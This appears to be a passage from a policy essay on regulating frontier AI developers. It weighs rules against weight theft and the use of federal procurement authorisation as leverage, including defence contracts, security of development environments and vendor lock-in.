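The objection that oversight makes a country less competitive is weakest for rules against theft. A foreign rival that steals a model's weights gets the results of years of research while doing almost none of the work, so a country that wants to stay ahead has its own reasons to prevent this. Rules that delay a release do put a country's developers at a disadvantage. Governments can reduce that disadvantage by applying the same rules to every model sold in their market, as the EU does, but they can't easily stop people from downloading a foreign model's weights. This is a reason to keep the top tier small and decisions quick, but it doesn't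 justify letting a developer run a model it can't control, because a foreign rival's carelessness wouldn't make that model any safer.

### Whether buying power is enough

Authorisation for federal use would be much easier to introduce than a new law, since the White House could begin with a policy memo, but it relies on developers wanting the government as a customer. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so the full amount would have been only 1.5% of it. Such a company could give up the contract if the security requirements would cost more than the contract was worth or slow its other work.

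Revenue may understate how much developers want government business. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. They presumably expected other benefits, such as later sales, influence or a reputation for reliability. Losing an authorisation would deprive them of some of these benefits, and a bank or hospital might also hesitate to buy a model that the government had rejected.

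The government could increase its leverage by requiring defence contractors to use only authorised models for government work, which would affect far more sales than the government's own purchases. But each added requirement gives developers another reason to stay out of the programme, and contractors would object if the best models were missing from the approved list.

The authorisation would also have to cover developers' own development environments. Agencies can already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, and Mitch and colleagues point out that this lets developers sell to the government without applying the full set of controls to those environments. Even if the copy of a model that serves an agency is well protected, a thief could steal a less protected copy from a research cluster.

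Buying power can also fail if the government depends too much on the seller, as happened with Microsoft's GCC High. An agency that builds its work around one AI model will find it hard to drop it, so the government should set its conditions before agencies rely on a model and keep a second supplier ready.

Procurement rules are still worth having because they protect the government's own work and could give assessors practice before a broader law takes effect, but they are a poor substitute for that law. If a developer keeps its most powerful model for internal use, that model has no procurement authorisation for the government to revoke.
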